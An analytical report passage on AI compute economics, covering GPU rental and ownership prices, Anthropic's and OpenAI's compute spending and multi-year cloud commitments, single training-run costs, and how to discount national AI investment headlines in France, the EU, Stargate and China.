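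Prices also depend on the date. In early March 2026, the B200's spot price was $0.91 per H100e-hour, barely above the cost of ownership and below the estimate for a long contract. A long contract signed in October 2025 would have looked too expensive for a few months, but a very good deal by the summer. Long contracts can also cost more than on-demand rental when they are signed. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Silicon Data's forward curve showed in April that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to be sure of having chips later. A contract signed in December 2026 probably costs more than the table shows, because hardware has become more expensive and providers can choose their customers.

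### Which price fits which buyer

The long-contract price, perhaps $1.10 to $1.40 per H100e-hour for contracts from 2025, is the best default for a frontier lab that rents most of its hardware. Google owns its chips, so the cost of ownership is a better measure for it, though that may be below $0.80 because Google avoids Nvidia's margin. Applying the spot price to all of a lab's chips would overstate its spending by a factor of two or three.

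A public buyer that wants a few hundred or a few thousand chips faces the market price for small customers, which was $2.74 to $3.53 an hour for an H100 in October 2026. Whether it should rent by the hour or for a year depends on how much it will use the chips. In October 2025, a one-year H100 contract cost about $1.70 an hour and on-demand capacity about $2.60, so the contract was cheaper for anyone who needed the chips more than 65 percent of the time. In a shortage like the one in early 2026, on-demand capacity may not be available, which is a serious problem for a public service that has promised researchers access.

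A government that builds its own supercomputer should use the cost of ownership instead. It gets perhaps an eighth less computing power for its money than a hyperscaler, but it can borrow more cheaply. If it counts only interest at 4 percent as its cost of capital, rather than the roughly 9 percent that Epoch AI's figures imply, the yearly cost in the main case falls 15 percent, from $8.5 billion to $7.2 billion per gigawatt. The two effects roughly cancel, so the hyperscaler's cost per H100e-hour is a fair estimate for the same chips, provided the government keeps the machine busy.

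A ministry with $100 million a year for computing can rent about 4,200 H100s all year at the October transaction price of $2.74 an hour. The same budget would cover around 9,200 H100e at the long-contract price and about 14,300 at the cost of ownership. An analyst who converts the budget at a lab's contract price would credit the ministry with more than twice the computing power it can rent.

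## What the frontier labs spend on compute

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than twenty times as much as in the whole of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the 2023 figure at $433 million and the growth since then at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The quarterly figure comes from the accounts Anthropic had to publish before selling shares. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. The accounts for 2026 are unaudited, but they are much better evidence than the testimony, leaks and press reports behind most figures for OpenAI.

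### Yearly budgets

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute took up 55 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. That is about $9.0 billion, and adding about $9.8 billion for the third quarter brings the nine-month total to $18.8 billion. If the bill stayed at its third-quarter level until December, the year would come to $29 billion. If it rose by another 77 percent, as it did between the second and third quarters, the year would come to $36 billion. If it grew at a fourfold yearly rate, or 41 percent per quarter, the year would come to about $33 billion, which is probably the best single estimate.

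According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. This implies that OpenAI spent about $17 billion in 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much that year, or about $7 billion.

| Lab | Period | Compute spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
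| Anthropic | 2023 | $0.43 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About $7 billion | Ratio to OpenAI's bill |
| Anthropic | January–September 2026 | $18.8 billion | Share-sale filing |
| Anthropic | 2026 | About $33 billion | Extrapolation |
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $7 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $17 billion | Brockman's testimony |
| OpenAI | 2026 | $50 billion | Plan, from the same testimony |

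If OpenAI keeps to its plan, its lead in spending will shrink from a factor of about 2.4 in 2025 to about 1.5 in 2026.

Forecasts for these budgets go out of date within months. In April 2026, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running their models. If OpenAI's share was $50 billion, Anthropic's was nearly $15 billion, and Anthropic spent more than that before the end of September.

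### Short-term capacity and its price

Part of Anthropic's increase reflects higher prices. The filing counts $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill as compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic gives this compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations as the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. All other compute came to $4.9 billion, less than the second quarter's total of $5.6 billion, so most of the growth came from short-term deals.

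Anthropic does not name the supplier, but it is probably SpaceX, whose AI division owns the Colossus data centers. SpaceX's largest customer paid it $5.03 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

The first version of the deal, from May, gives an idea of the price. robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes SpaceX's own filing, which lists about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month. The hourly price is

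$15 billion ÷ (325,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.27 per chip-hour.

The chips are a mix of generations. If they were all H100s and H200s, the price would be $5.27 per H100e-hour, and if they were all GB200s, it would be $2.08. Even the lower price is well above the $1.10 to $1.40 paid under a long contract from 2025. Converting Anthropic's whole third-quarter bill at the long-contract price would therefore overstate the lab's computing power, perhaps by a third or more.

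### Research, training and serving users

The labs disclose little about how they divide their computing power. The fullest breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which the Longterm Wiki summarises as $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference. Most of the $5 billion probably went to experiments and to models that OpenAI never released.

Epoch AI relies on reports in The Information that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 totaled about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training. If Anthropic spent $7 billion on compute, training made up nearly 60 percent of that.

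The figures for 2026 are harder to use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development. Together these exceed the total compute bill of $9.0 billion by a third, so the second figure must include costs other than compute, perhaps salaries. If all of the $2.4 billion was compute, serving customers took up 27 percent of the bill, close to OpenAI's 29 percent in 2024.

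On this evidence, research and training still take up most of a frontier lab's compute budget. The evidence is weak, though, because it covers different years and depends on how each company separates serving customers from other work.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its budget. The table lists its main cloud contracts, using the amended filing of 2 November where it changed the figures. The terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and those for SpaceXAI and the later TPU capacity come from Zinner. The total for the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda comes from Parekh's breakdown of the draft filing.

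| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from early 2027 |
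| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Several years | Parts depend on financing and leases |
| Google and others, TPU capacity | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery and price |

The first three amounts are minimums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceXAI amount is a maximum, and that contract is the easiest for Anthropic to leave. Spread evenly over the contract terms, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year. SpaceXAI would be Anthropic's most expensive supplier, at $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

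A minimum payment can also be much lower than the cost of the capacity in the same announcement. When Amazon and Anthropic announced their deal, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) described it as more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's ownership cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, 5 gigawatts would cost over $42 billion a year, but the minimum averages $11 billion. Amazon's own chips are cheaper than the Nvidia hardware used to calculate that ownership cost, but not by a factor of four, so Anthropic will either use much less than 5 gigawatts for most of the decade or pay far more than the minimum.

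### Why the totals differ

Anthropic left the total for all commitments blank in its filing of 26 October, and reporters who added up the contracts got very different results. Kahn gives three totals in one article. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, each give a different total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic published its own total on 2 November and raised it on 10 November, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported.

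| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums plus the SpaceXAI maximum |
| $475 billion | Kahn | The same, plus Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 and 2027, plus the later TPU capacity |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts, including equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, Parekh | Cloud contracts, chip leases and, in the draft, up to $150 billion under negotiation |
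| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rounded total for compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchases and leases signed up to and after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

Most of the differences come from two items. The equipment leases, mainly for TPUs from Broadcom, probably account for the difference between Kahn's $475 billion and Tully's $630 billion. The draft filing put them at $160 billion or more. The other item is the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Adding the lower estimate of its cost, $125 billion, to Tully's total gives $755 billion, close to the $750 billion in other reports.

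Forlini's total includes the later TPU capacity but apparently leaves out $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, a programme in which Anthropic leases chips and has partners run them in dedicated data centers. Forlini also writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of contracts on 31 December 2025, which can't be right for most of them because the Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI deals date from 2026.

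The contracts were also growing. The Google minimum was $111 billion in the draft that leaked in October, $114.5 billion in the public filing and $121.3 billion a week later. Any total for Anthropic's commitments therefore needs an exact date.

The latest total of $900.9 billion is the best one to quote, but it covers payments until 2045 and they are very uneven. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The yearly averages are

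October 2026 to September 2027: $70.7 billion

October 2027 to December 2030: $380.9 billion ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $117 billion a year

2031 to 2045: $449.3 billion ÷ 15 years ≈ $30 billion a year.

The $900.9 billion averages $47 billion a year over the 19 years it covers, which is far from the average in any of these periods. The figures fall after 2030 only because Anthropic has so far signed fewer contracts for those years.

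Some of the earlier $895.4 billion may never be paid. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of it belongs to arrangements that can be cancelled or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Nearly all of that $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027, so the commitments for the coming year are much firmer than the total.

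Anthropic can also afford the coming year's spending. Sean puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion on 30 September, before the share sale. Spending in later years depends on revenue it has not yet earned, and partly on financing from its suppliers. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes about $35 billion of debt for Anthropic's TPU leases, with conditional support from Broadcom. It concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. That seems right for 2027, but the $117 billion a year that follows will be harder to finance.

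### OpenAI's $600 billion and $856 billion

OpenAI's best-known compute totals are spending plans, whereas Anthropic's total consists of signed contracts. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal gave a figure of about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

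Some of the 43 percent increase may come from a change of definition. The February figure covered "compute", while the July figure covered computing power and infrastructure, which could include buildings and power supply. The same presentation reduced OpenAI's expected cash shortfall for the period from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction, which means part of the $856 billion will not come out of OpenAI's own cash.

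If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and its spending then grows at a constant rate, that rate must be about 45 percent a year for the total to reach $600 billion by the end of 2030, or about 65 percent for it to reach $856 billion. Even the higher plan implies a sharp slowdown from the threefold growth of recent years.

The higher plan roughly matches OpenAI's capacity forecasts. According to Epoch AI, the company expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. At 2025 long-contract prices, 12 gigawatts would cost $144 to $168 billion a year. Under the higher plan, spending grows 65 percent a year and reaches about $135 billion in 2028, the first full year with that capacity. Under the lower plan it reaches only $105 billion, so the higher figure, from July, is more believable, at least if OpenAI keeps to its timetable.

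In September, Parekh compared another total for OpenAI, $750 billion, with The Information's count of $517 billion in Anthropic deals. Muppidi's *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* reported an older projection that OpenAI would spend about $235 billion on training and running models through 2028. That projection covers fewer years than the later totals, so the difference does not show that OpenAI's plans nearly quadrupled. The $500 billion announced for Stargate overlaps with OpenAI's plans to an unknown extent, and adding it to any of these totals would count some sites twice.

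### Labs whose parent companies own the data centers

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own large data centers, so any rent they pay to cloud companies covers only part of the computing power their labs use. The figure usually quoted for data center owners like these is capital spending, the money they put into buildings and equipment each year. By contrast, Tully found that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its compute bill.

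In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put hyperscalers' expected AI capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that hyperscaler capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI has also given a higher estimate for AI capital spending, close to $1 trillion a year. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI data centers.

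These sums are much smaller when spread over the life of the equipment. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, $700 billion would build about 18 gigawatts of IT power, which would cost about $157 billion a year to own. That is still nearly twice the $83 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together will probably spend in 2026, but comparing the full $700 billion with their spending would suggest a factor of eight.

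Even the $157 billion overstates spending on new computing power. Axios notes that some of the $700 billion pays for leases and power contracts for future sites, and for the upkeep of existing systems. Much of the rest buys capacity for other companies. Google and Amazon rent data centers to Anthropic, and Microsoft and Oracle do the same for OpenAI. Adding the labs' budgets to the hyperscalers' capital spending would therefore count many of the same machines twice.

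A notional budget for Google DeepMind has to start from its chips. Epoch AI estimates that the lab used between 1 and 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, with 1.6 million as the central value. At an ownership cost of $0.80 per H100e-hour, the calculation is

1.6 million × $0.80 × 8,760 ≈ $11 billion a year,

with a range of $7 to $18 billion. If DeepMind had to rent the same capacity at the long-contract price, it would pay $15 to $20 billion, about as much as OpenAI spent in 2025. For computing power, then, the two labs were about level at the end of 2025, even though Google's costs were probably lower.

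Meta could be treated in the same way, but it also uses its chips to select posts and advertisements for its social networks, and the lab's share is uncertain. SpaceXAI is even harder to assess because it owns both Colossus sites but rents out much of their capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. Ranking labs by the sites they own would credit SpaceXAI with chips that Anthropic uses to train and run Claude. Lab budgets should therefore be based on users' figures, and site costs on owners' figures.

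### What one training run costs

Training a single model costs far less than a lab spends in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a useful example, since it is a round number near the scale of recent frontier models. If the chips reach 30 percent of their peak speed, the run takes

10^26 ÷ (0.3 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.68 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 47 million H100e-hours.

At $2.50 per hour, the run would cost about $120 million. It would cost $51 to $66 million at the long-contract price and about $37 million at the cost of ownership. Anthropic spent $107 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so the run at $2.50 per hour would cost about as much as the company spent in 26 hours.

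Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Some of these models advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Even if Anthropic had trained ten models in 2026 with 10^26 FLOP each and paid $2.50 an hour, the final training runs would have cost $1.2 billion, less than 4 percent of its estimated budget for the year.

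Larger training runs are still a small share of a lab's spending. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies 440 million H100e-hours at the same utilisation, or $1.1 billion at $2.50 per H100e-hour. That is about 2 percent of OpenAI's planned spending for 2026.

The cost of a training run depends on the assumed utilisation. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from text it has produced itself, because memory limits the chips as it does in inference. With 10 percent utilisation and chips at $2.50 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $350 million, which is still a small part of the budget.

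The rest of the money pays for serving users, experiments, and models that never leave the lab. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and these figures are consistent with that view. A lab needs to try many ideas before it knows which final run is worth doing, and the cost of the final run doesn't include those attempts.

A training run also costs much less than the cluster it runs on. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $4.9 billion to build and would complete the 10^26 FLOP run in 19 to 20 days, about 1 percent of its working life. A cluster of 10,000 would take more than six months. At the same hourly price both runs would cost $120 million, but a developer with the larger cluster could train ten such models in the time it took a developer with the smaller one to train one.

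## National announcements made up mostly of private or state-linked money

In February 2025 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced €109 billion (then $112 billion) of investment in AI, almost none of which was to come from the French government. The total was more than twice what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but it combined what many companies might spend over an unstated number of years.

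Five questions help to reduce such a headline to a figure that can stand next to a compute budget:

1. Who pays? A government's own spending, loans and investments are public money. Everything else is mobilised money, including investment from funds that belong to another state.
2. Over how many years?
3. How much goes to computing power, and not to research grants, training courses or power stations?
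4. How much is new, and how much had the same investors or ministries already announced?
5. How much have the parties contracted or built?

The first four give a yearly sum:

yearly money for computing = headline × payer's share × computing share × new share ÷ years.

A government that provides 20 percent of a five-year, €50 billion programme contributes €10 billion. If half of that is for computing and 80 percent of the computing money is new, the government adds €0.8 billion a year for computing. The answer to the fifth question indicates how reliable this estimate is.

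### France's €109 billion

In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) described the sum as private investment, foreign and French, "for the years to come". Stargardter (2025) listed the main pledges for Reuters in *FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit*. The lower figure for the Emirates comes from SiliconANGLE (2025).

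| Investor | Pledge | Purpose or status |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | Data centers, with first funds from the Emirati investment firm MGX |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | AI projects |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion | First phase of a supercomputer, under a memorandum of understanding |
| Amazon | €6 billion | Cloud infrastructure by 2031 |
| Digital Realty | Up to €6 billion | Data centers around Paris and in Marseille |
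| Apollo | $5 billion (€4.8 billion) | Energy projects related to AI |
| Equinix | €0.6 billion | Data centers around Paris and in Bordeaux |
| Mistral AI | No sum listed | A supercomputer |

These pledges total between €77 billion and €97 billion, most of it from the Emirates and Brookfield. Amazon had already pledged at least €1.2 billion of its share in May 2024. Some of the money, such as Apollo's pledge, was not directly for computing.

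French public funding for AI is about 2 percent of the announced total. A report by the French Sénat puts the cost of the national AI strategy at €2.4 billion, and a deputy at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale counted €2.5 billion of public funds since 2018. Both figures cover AI policy in general, not only chips.

Any spending period is a guess. If the investors spent everything between 2025 and 2030, they would average €18 billion a year, which is probably too fast because large sites wait years for electricity. *Rencontres des Centres de données* (Ministère délégué chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, January 2026) named five "fast track" sites that could each get more than 700 MW, but only within three to four years.

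The same release is the best official account of delivery. The state had identified 63 suitable sites, and 26 of them had a developer. Developers were looking for 28.6 GW, of which 5.8 GW had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, €109 billion would build and equip roughly 4 GW of data centres, so the 5.8 GW would be enough for the full amount. However, some of that power is for projects announced later, and a grid connection doesn't mean that chips have been ordered.

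One of the five sites, at Fouju near Paris, combines French public money, Emirati state money and private money. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, and MGX, an Emirati fund, intend to build Europe's largest AI campus there with Mistral AI and NVIDIA (*MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI et NVIDIA annoncent la création d'une joint-venture*, 2025). Le Fil IA reported at the end of November, in *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), that environmental groups had brought six legal challenges against the project, which could reach 1.4 GW.

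At the Choose France investment summit in June 2026, companies pledged another €93 billion across 71 projects (Stanciuc, 2026, *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*). SoftBank alone offered up to €75 billion for 5 GW of data centers. *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) counts only SoftBank's first phase, €45 billion for 3.1 GW, as a firm commitment. The rest consists of maximum amounts that depend on conditions, and multi-year plans.

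SoftBank's pledge also looks too small for the capacity attached to it. At the June 2026 exchange rate of about $1.15 to the euro, it comes to $17 billion per gigawatt. That is more than the cost of a building and its grid connection, but only slightly more than half the price of a data center with its chips installed. Either SoftBank expects its customers to supply much of the hardware, or the pledge will have to grow.

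Totals for the summit differ too. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gives more than €110 billion for AI and data centers alone, which exceeds the other reported total of €93 billion for the whole summit. The higher figure probably includes earlier pledges or comes from confusing this summit with the one in February 2025. Chang also reports warnings from officials and investors that grid limits and permits could delay the projects.

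### InvestAI and the gigafactories

The day after Macron's speech, the European Commission launched InvestAI. Its *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 latest-generation AI chips. The fund is the only part of the €200 billion that the Commission clearly assigned to large-scale computing.

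Even the €20 billion is only partly public money. The EU budget is meant to take on some of the risk to attract other investors, but the statement doesn't include the public share. The public money isn't all new either. The Commission said its initial contribution would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and that member states could redirect regional development money. It gave no schedule, so any yearly figure would be a guess.

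The planned sum per site is easier to check. Four gigafactories would share €20 billion, or €5 billion each ($5.8 billion at the June 2026 rate). The table compares this with the capital cost of 100,000 chips at the prices hyperscalers pay.

| Chip | Capital cost of 100,000 chips | Chips that €5 billion buys | Computing power that €5 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.9 billion | 118,000 | 118,000 H100e |
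| GB200 | $7.9 billion | 73,000 | 184,000 H100e |
| GB300 | $9.4 billion | 62,000 | 156,000 H100e |
| Rubin | about $16 billion | 36,000 | about 320,000 H100e |

The budget matches the cost of 100,000 H100s, which were already a generation old when the Commission announced it. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 or so GB200s at Colossus 2, about as many chips as planned for a gigafactory, cost $9.1 billion (€7.9 billion). A gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s would need about €3 billion from outside the fund, and one with Rubin chips about €9 billion. European consortia would probably pay more than hyperscalers, which would widen the funding gap.

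The fund is supposed to attract outside money, so the shortfall doesn't mean the plan will fail. French companies have bid to build a gigafactory for €10 billion, according to a report that Stanciuc cites. That is $11.5 billion, somewhat more than 100,000 GB300s would cost. The chip count is a poor target in any case, because chips differ in power. A site with 36,000 Rubin chips would fall nearly two thirds short of the target but have three times the computing power of 100,000 H100s.

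Adding France's headline figure to the EU's risks double counting, because a data center in France could count towards both. Institut Montaigne's *Infrastructures numériques* adds them and describes the total of more than €300 billion as "invested", although neither sum had been spent.

### Stargate in the United States and the Emirates

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX presented Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI. Donald Trump announced it, but the federal government was not an investor. MGX is an Emirati state-linked fund that is also backing a large part of the investment announced in France.

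A high share of the plan's money is for computing, because the plan consists of data centers and their contents. $500 billion spread evenly over four years is $125 billion a year, two and a half times OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. But the $125 billion would be capital cost, while OpenAI's budget is largely rent, so the two can't be added.

At $38 billion per gigawatt, the first Stargate site, Abilene, is worth $31 billion if all the capacity that Epoch AI lists is running, or $23 billion counting only the part that Oracle has confirmed. That is about 5 or 6 percent of the announced money, and by November 2026 nearly half of the four years had passed. Even if the other Stargate sites had added as much as Abilene, the partners would have had to build far faster in the second half of the period than in the first.

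G42, which is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI, is linked to the state through its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the Emirates' national security adviser and the chairman of MGX. The partners announced the project's planned capacity rather than its cost in dollars. It is due to have one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW expected in 2026.

Epoch AI projects 250,000 H100e for December 2026, which is consistent with those first 200 MW if the chips are GB300s. That capacity would cost around $9 billion at hyperscaler prices. The full gigawatt would cost about $38 billion, or more if that figure leaves out cooling. The December date is a forecast, so the capacity in place needs to be checked before it is counted as the country's.

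G42's spending is much closer to public money than SoftBank's spending in France, because the people who direct it also help run the state. But the chips serve the state less directly than a public supercomputer would, because an American lab is their main user. A list of Emirati national capacity and a list of OpenAI's capacity could therefore both correctly include the same chips.

### China and Huawei's Horinger site

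China has no single headline figure like France's. The state invests through ministries, local governments and public funds, and the companies that build the data centers report their own spending separately, so estimates of state money are imprecise. The French deputy who counted €2.5 billion for France put China's figure at several tens of billions of dollars, through the state and public or semi-public bodies, but didn't give a period.

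Company spending is somewhat clearer. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese internet companies would invest $70 billion in data centers in 2026, about a tenth of what American hyperscalers were expected to spend on AI that year. Lack of money is not the main reason for the gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that Tencent cut capital spending by a quarter in one year because it could not get enough chips.

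Official figures suggest that China has a modest stock of computing power. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the country had 788 × 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit format by June 2025, and that the market research firm IDC expected 1,037 × 10^18 by the end of that year. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 0.8 million and 1.05 million H100e. Epoch AI's share of 10 percent for China would mean about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Chips sold but not yet installed and chips missing from official statistics could each explain part of the difference.

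Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. Satellite images showed four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power. Three appeared to be running, judging by signs such as moving fans and parked cars. Cottier and Bye estimated that these buildings held 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips, based on Huawei's chip sales and allowing four months between sale and installation.

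Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This was about 7 percent of the 1.112 million H100e that Epoch AI then listed for Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its Colossus 2 figure to 1.475 million, which lowers the share to 5.5 percent. A fourth building, expected to open on 22 December, would bring Horinger to 104,000 H100e and the share back to 7 percent. The width of the interval matters more than these revisions, because at the upper end Horinger would have nearly a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

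Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of the buildings in operation at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. Colossus 2 had cost $32,000 per H100e when it had 1.112 million H100e. As with New Carlisle and Pryor, the whole difference comes from power. Horinger needs about 2,100 watts of IT power per H100e, and Colossus 2 needs about 850. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* found nearly the same ratio, with Huawei's system using 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's.

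Comparing how much compute a dollar buys requires Chinese prices. ChinaTalk compared two 400 MW data centers, one in China with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems and one in the United States with Nvidia's GB200 racks. The last two rows of the table are calculated from its figures, using 0.76 H100e per Ascend 910C and 2.53 per GB200.

| | China, Huawei | United States, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that fit in 400 MW | 520 | 2,154 |
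| Price per system | $8 million | $2.6 million |
| Hardware | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Computing power | 152,000 H100e | 392,000 H100e |
| Capital cost per H100e | $43,000 | $24,000 |

At these prices, a dollar buys 43 percent fewer H100e in China, compared with 59 percent fewer by Epoch AI's method. Construction costs less there, at about $6 million per megawatt compared with $10 million, but the saving is too small to offset the cost of Huawei's hardware, which is nearly twice as expensive per H100e and uses far more of the available power. Cheap electricity saves only about $250 million over three years. Both totals exclude the network between racks, and ChinaTalk stresses that hardware prices are uncertain.

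H100e also understates the performance of Huawei's system, which reads its memory more than twice as fast as Nvidia's. ChinaTalk estimated that, with memory as the limit, the Chinese site could sustain 128,000 × 10^15 operations per second in training and the American one 248,000 × 10^15. By that measure, China's disadvantage per dollar shrinks to about 25 percent, though networks and software could widen it again.

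The underlying cause is access to chips and their parts. American export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, and Huawei has to build its own with older manufacturing processes and scarce high-bandwidth memory. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, and Epoch AI expects that to rise to nine times by 2028.

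Chip supply therefore limits China before money does, so doubling the sum in a Chinese announcement would not double the computing power it buys. Huawei's chips from 2025 equal about 530,000 H100e, and data centers for all of them would cost $23 billion at ChinaTalk's prices, a third of what Goldman Sachs expected Chinese internet companies to invest in 2026. The rest of that investment has to go to other chips, ordinary servers or sites abroad.

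Horinger's next building is unlikely to change this. Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips and to bring the campus to 141,000 H100e. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million H100e a year earlier.

### The dispute over mobilised money

Macron argues that private pledges should count because they create computing capacity on French soil. The host country can tax a data center, inspect it and apply its own law to the operator, whoever paid for the chips. The French state also supported these projects by finding sites, organising grid connections and setting up a task force that was helping 52 companies by January 2026. Leaving out private money altogether would also make the United States look like a minor power in AI, since companies own nearly all of its computing capacity.

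Critics respond that hosting data centers does not give France control over them. Stanciuc, drawing on Bloomberg, writes that Macron's pitch relies largely on money and infrastructure he does not control. Kloetzli (2026), in *Data centers en France*, cites a parliamentary inquiry that found more than 90 percent of the power reserved for French data center projects was for non-European companies. The inquiry's rapporteur, Chatelain, argues in *Une enquête sur nos vulnérabilités* that locating a data center in France does not guarantee sovereignty, which depends on who uses its storage and computing power. Chatelain wants a moratorium on projects that fail this test.

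As an example of the risk, Kloetzli cites the summer of 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to temporarily cut off foreign nationals from its most powerful models. A French data center full of Anthropic's chips would not have helped French users unless French law could have compelled the company to keep serving them.

The critics are right that mobilised money does not belong in a figure for state spending, because a government can't assign SoftBank's chips to its universities or decide which models run on them. Macron's supporters have the better argument on where computing power is located, provided that the count uses running data centers and treats other countries the same way.

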